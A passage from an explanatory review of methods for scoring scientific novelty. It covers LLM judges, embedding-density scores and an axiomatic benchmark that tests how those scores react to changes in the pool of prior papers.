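The absolute results are still poor. Macro-F1 over the five grades ranged from 20.0 to 25.2 out of 100, while commercial models with an ordinary prompt scored between 15.1 and 17.1. Random guessing that used each grade as often as the reviewers did would score about 20. Ordinary prompting does worse because a judge gets zero for any grade it never correctly identifies. Much of the improvement could therefore come from using all five grades.

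Comparing probe results from the start and end of the reasoning also raises doubts about hidden knowledge. For GPT-OSS-20B, a classifier that read the model's state at the first token of the reasoning scored 22.7, compared with 22.8 at the last token. For Gemma 3 12B, the classifier did better at the first token. In these two models, at least, the reasoning did not measurably improve the classifier's results.

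None of this corrects for wording specifically. The internal states are computed from the same text, so confident phrasing can influence them too. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside users of commercial models don't have.

### Distance from other papers

Some researchers calculate novelty from an idea's position among published papers instead of using a written verdict. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines this position as a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the meaning of an abstract. Its database holds about 25 million papers from the biomedical index PubMed and 2.6 million from the preprint server arXiv.

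For any text x, let D(x) be its average distance from its 50 nearest papers:

D(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀) / 50.

The program calculates D for the idea and for each of its 100 nearest papers. The novelty score is the percentage of those papers whose D is no larger than the idea's. If the idea has a D of 0.30 and 80 of the papers have a D of 0.30 or less, the idea scores 80, which means it lies in a sparser area than most of those papers.

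Comparing an idea with its neighbors matters because some fields are more crowded than others. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a random novel paper would score above a random non-novel one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the novel papers came from medicine and the others from machine learning, their method's accuracy was 0.795, compared with 0.597 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 given ten related papers and 0.362 for an older score based on distance alone. Within machine learning, however, the older score was slightly more accurate than the new one (0.856 compared with 0.820).

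This was an easy test, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The novel papers were recent, and the non-novel ones were famous older papers such as *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind today's language models. Thousands of later papers lie close to a paper like that. A restatement of an obscure paper may have very few close neighbors, so its score could remain high. Even an exact copy of a published paper is at distance zero from only one of its 50 neighbors, so if the other 49 average 0.30, its D is still 0.294.

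### Changing the prior work

Rewriting experiments keep the prior work fixed and change the text. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, do the reverse. They keep a paper's text the same and change the pool of earlier papers that a system can compare it with. Their requirements, which they call axioms, are that the paper's score should

- fall when the pool covers more of the paper's content;
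- rise when the pool becomes less relevant, for example because it comes from another field;
- fall when the pool contains later papers, which have had more time to catch up.

These tests don't need anyone to judge how novel a paper is. Adding an exact copy of a paper to the pool should lower its score, however original the paper is. Liu and Zhai applied the tests to papers on ten AI topics, with about 100 papers per topic, and counted how often each score moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counted as a failure.

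The tests covered ten systems, including Wang and colleagues' density score and an older score based on the distance to the nearest paper. Both scores fell almost every time the pool gained an exact copy or a paraphrase. Encouragingly, this means ordinary rewording doesn't prevent them from detecting a copy of a whole paper. However, the tests count any fall, however small, so they don't show whether the copy would be rejected.

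Both scores did worse when the earlier work was scattered. When Liu and Zhai paraphrased a quarter of a paper's claims and added each one to a different paper in the pool, the nearest-paper score fell in 66% of cases and the density score in 53%. Adding all the claims to a single paper is closer to a restatement, so it should lower the score further than scattering them. It did so in 69% of cases for the nearest-paper score but in only 7% for the density score, because the density score responds more to several fairly similar papers than to one very similar one.

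RAG-Novelty, a language-model judge that reads the paper along with a summary of related work, failed more seriously. It was the only system whose scores clearly correlated with ICLR reviewers' ratings of technical novelty, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Yet it failed to detect an exact copy in the pool. When Liu and Zhai replaced its summary of related work with one for another paper chosen at random, the correlation fell only to 0.68. The judge evidently based its scores mostly on the title and abstract.

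Liu and Zhai argue that RAG-Novelty was rating general quality. Its correlation with the novelty ratings disappeared among accepted papers, but this is weak evidence because nearly all the accepted papers in their sample had high novelty ratings, which left little variation for any judge to match. The swapped summaries are stronger evidence. The correlation also remained after the papers were thoroughly paraphrased, so the exact wording can't explain it. RAG-Novelty could be responding to the topic, the apparent quality of the work, or claims of newness that the paraphrase preserved.
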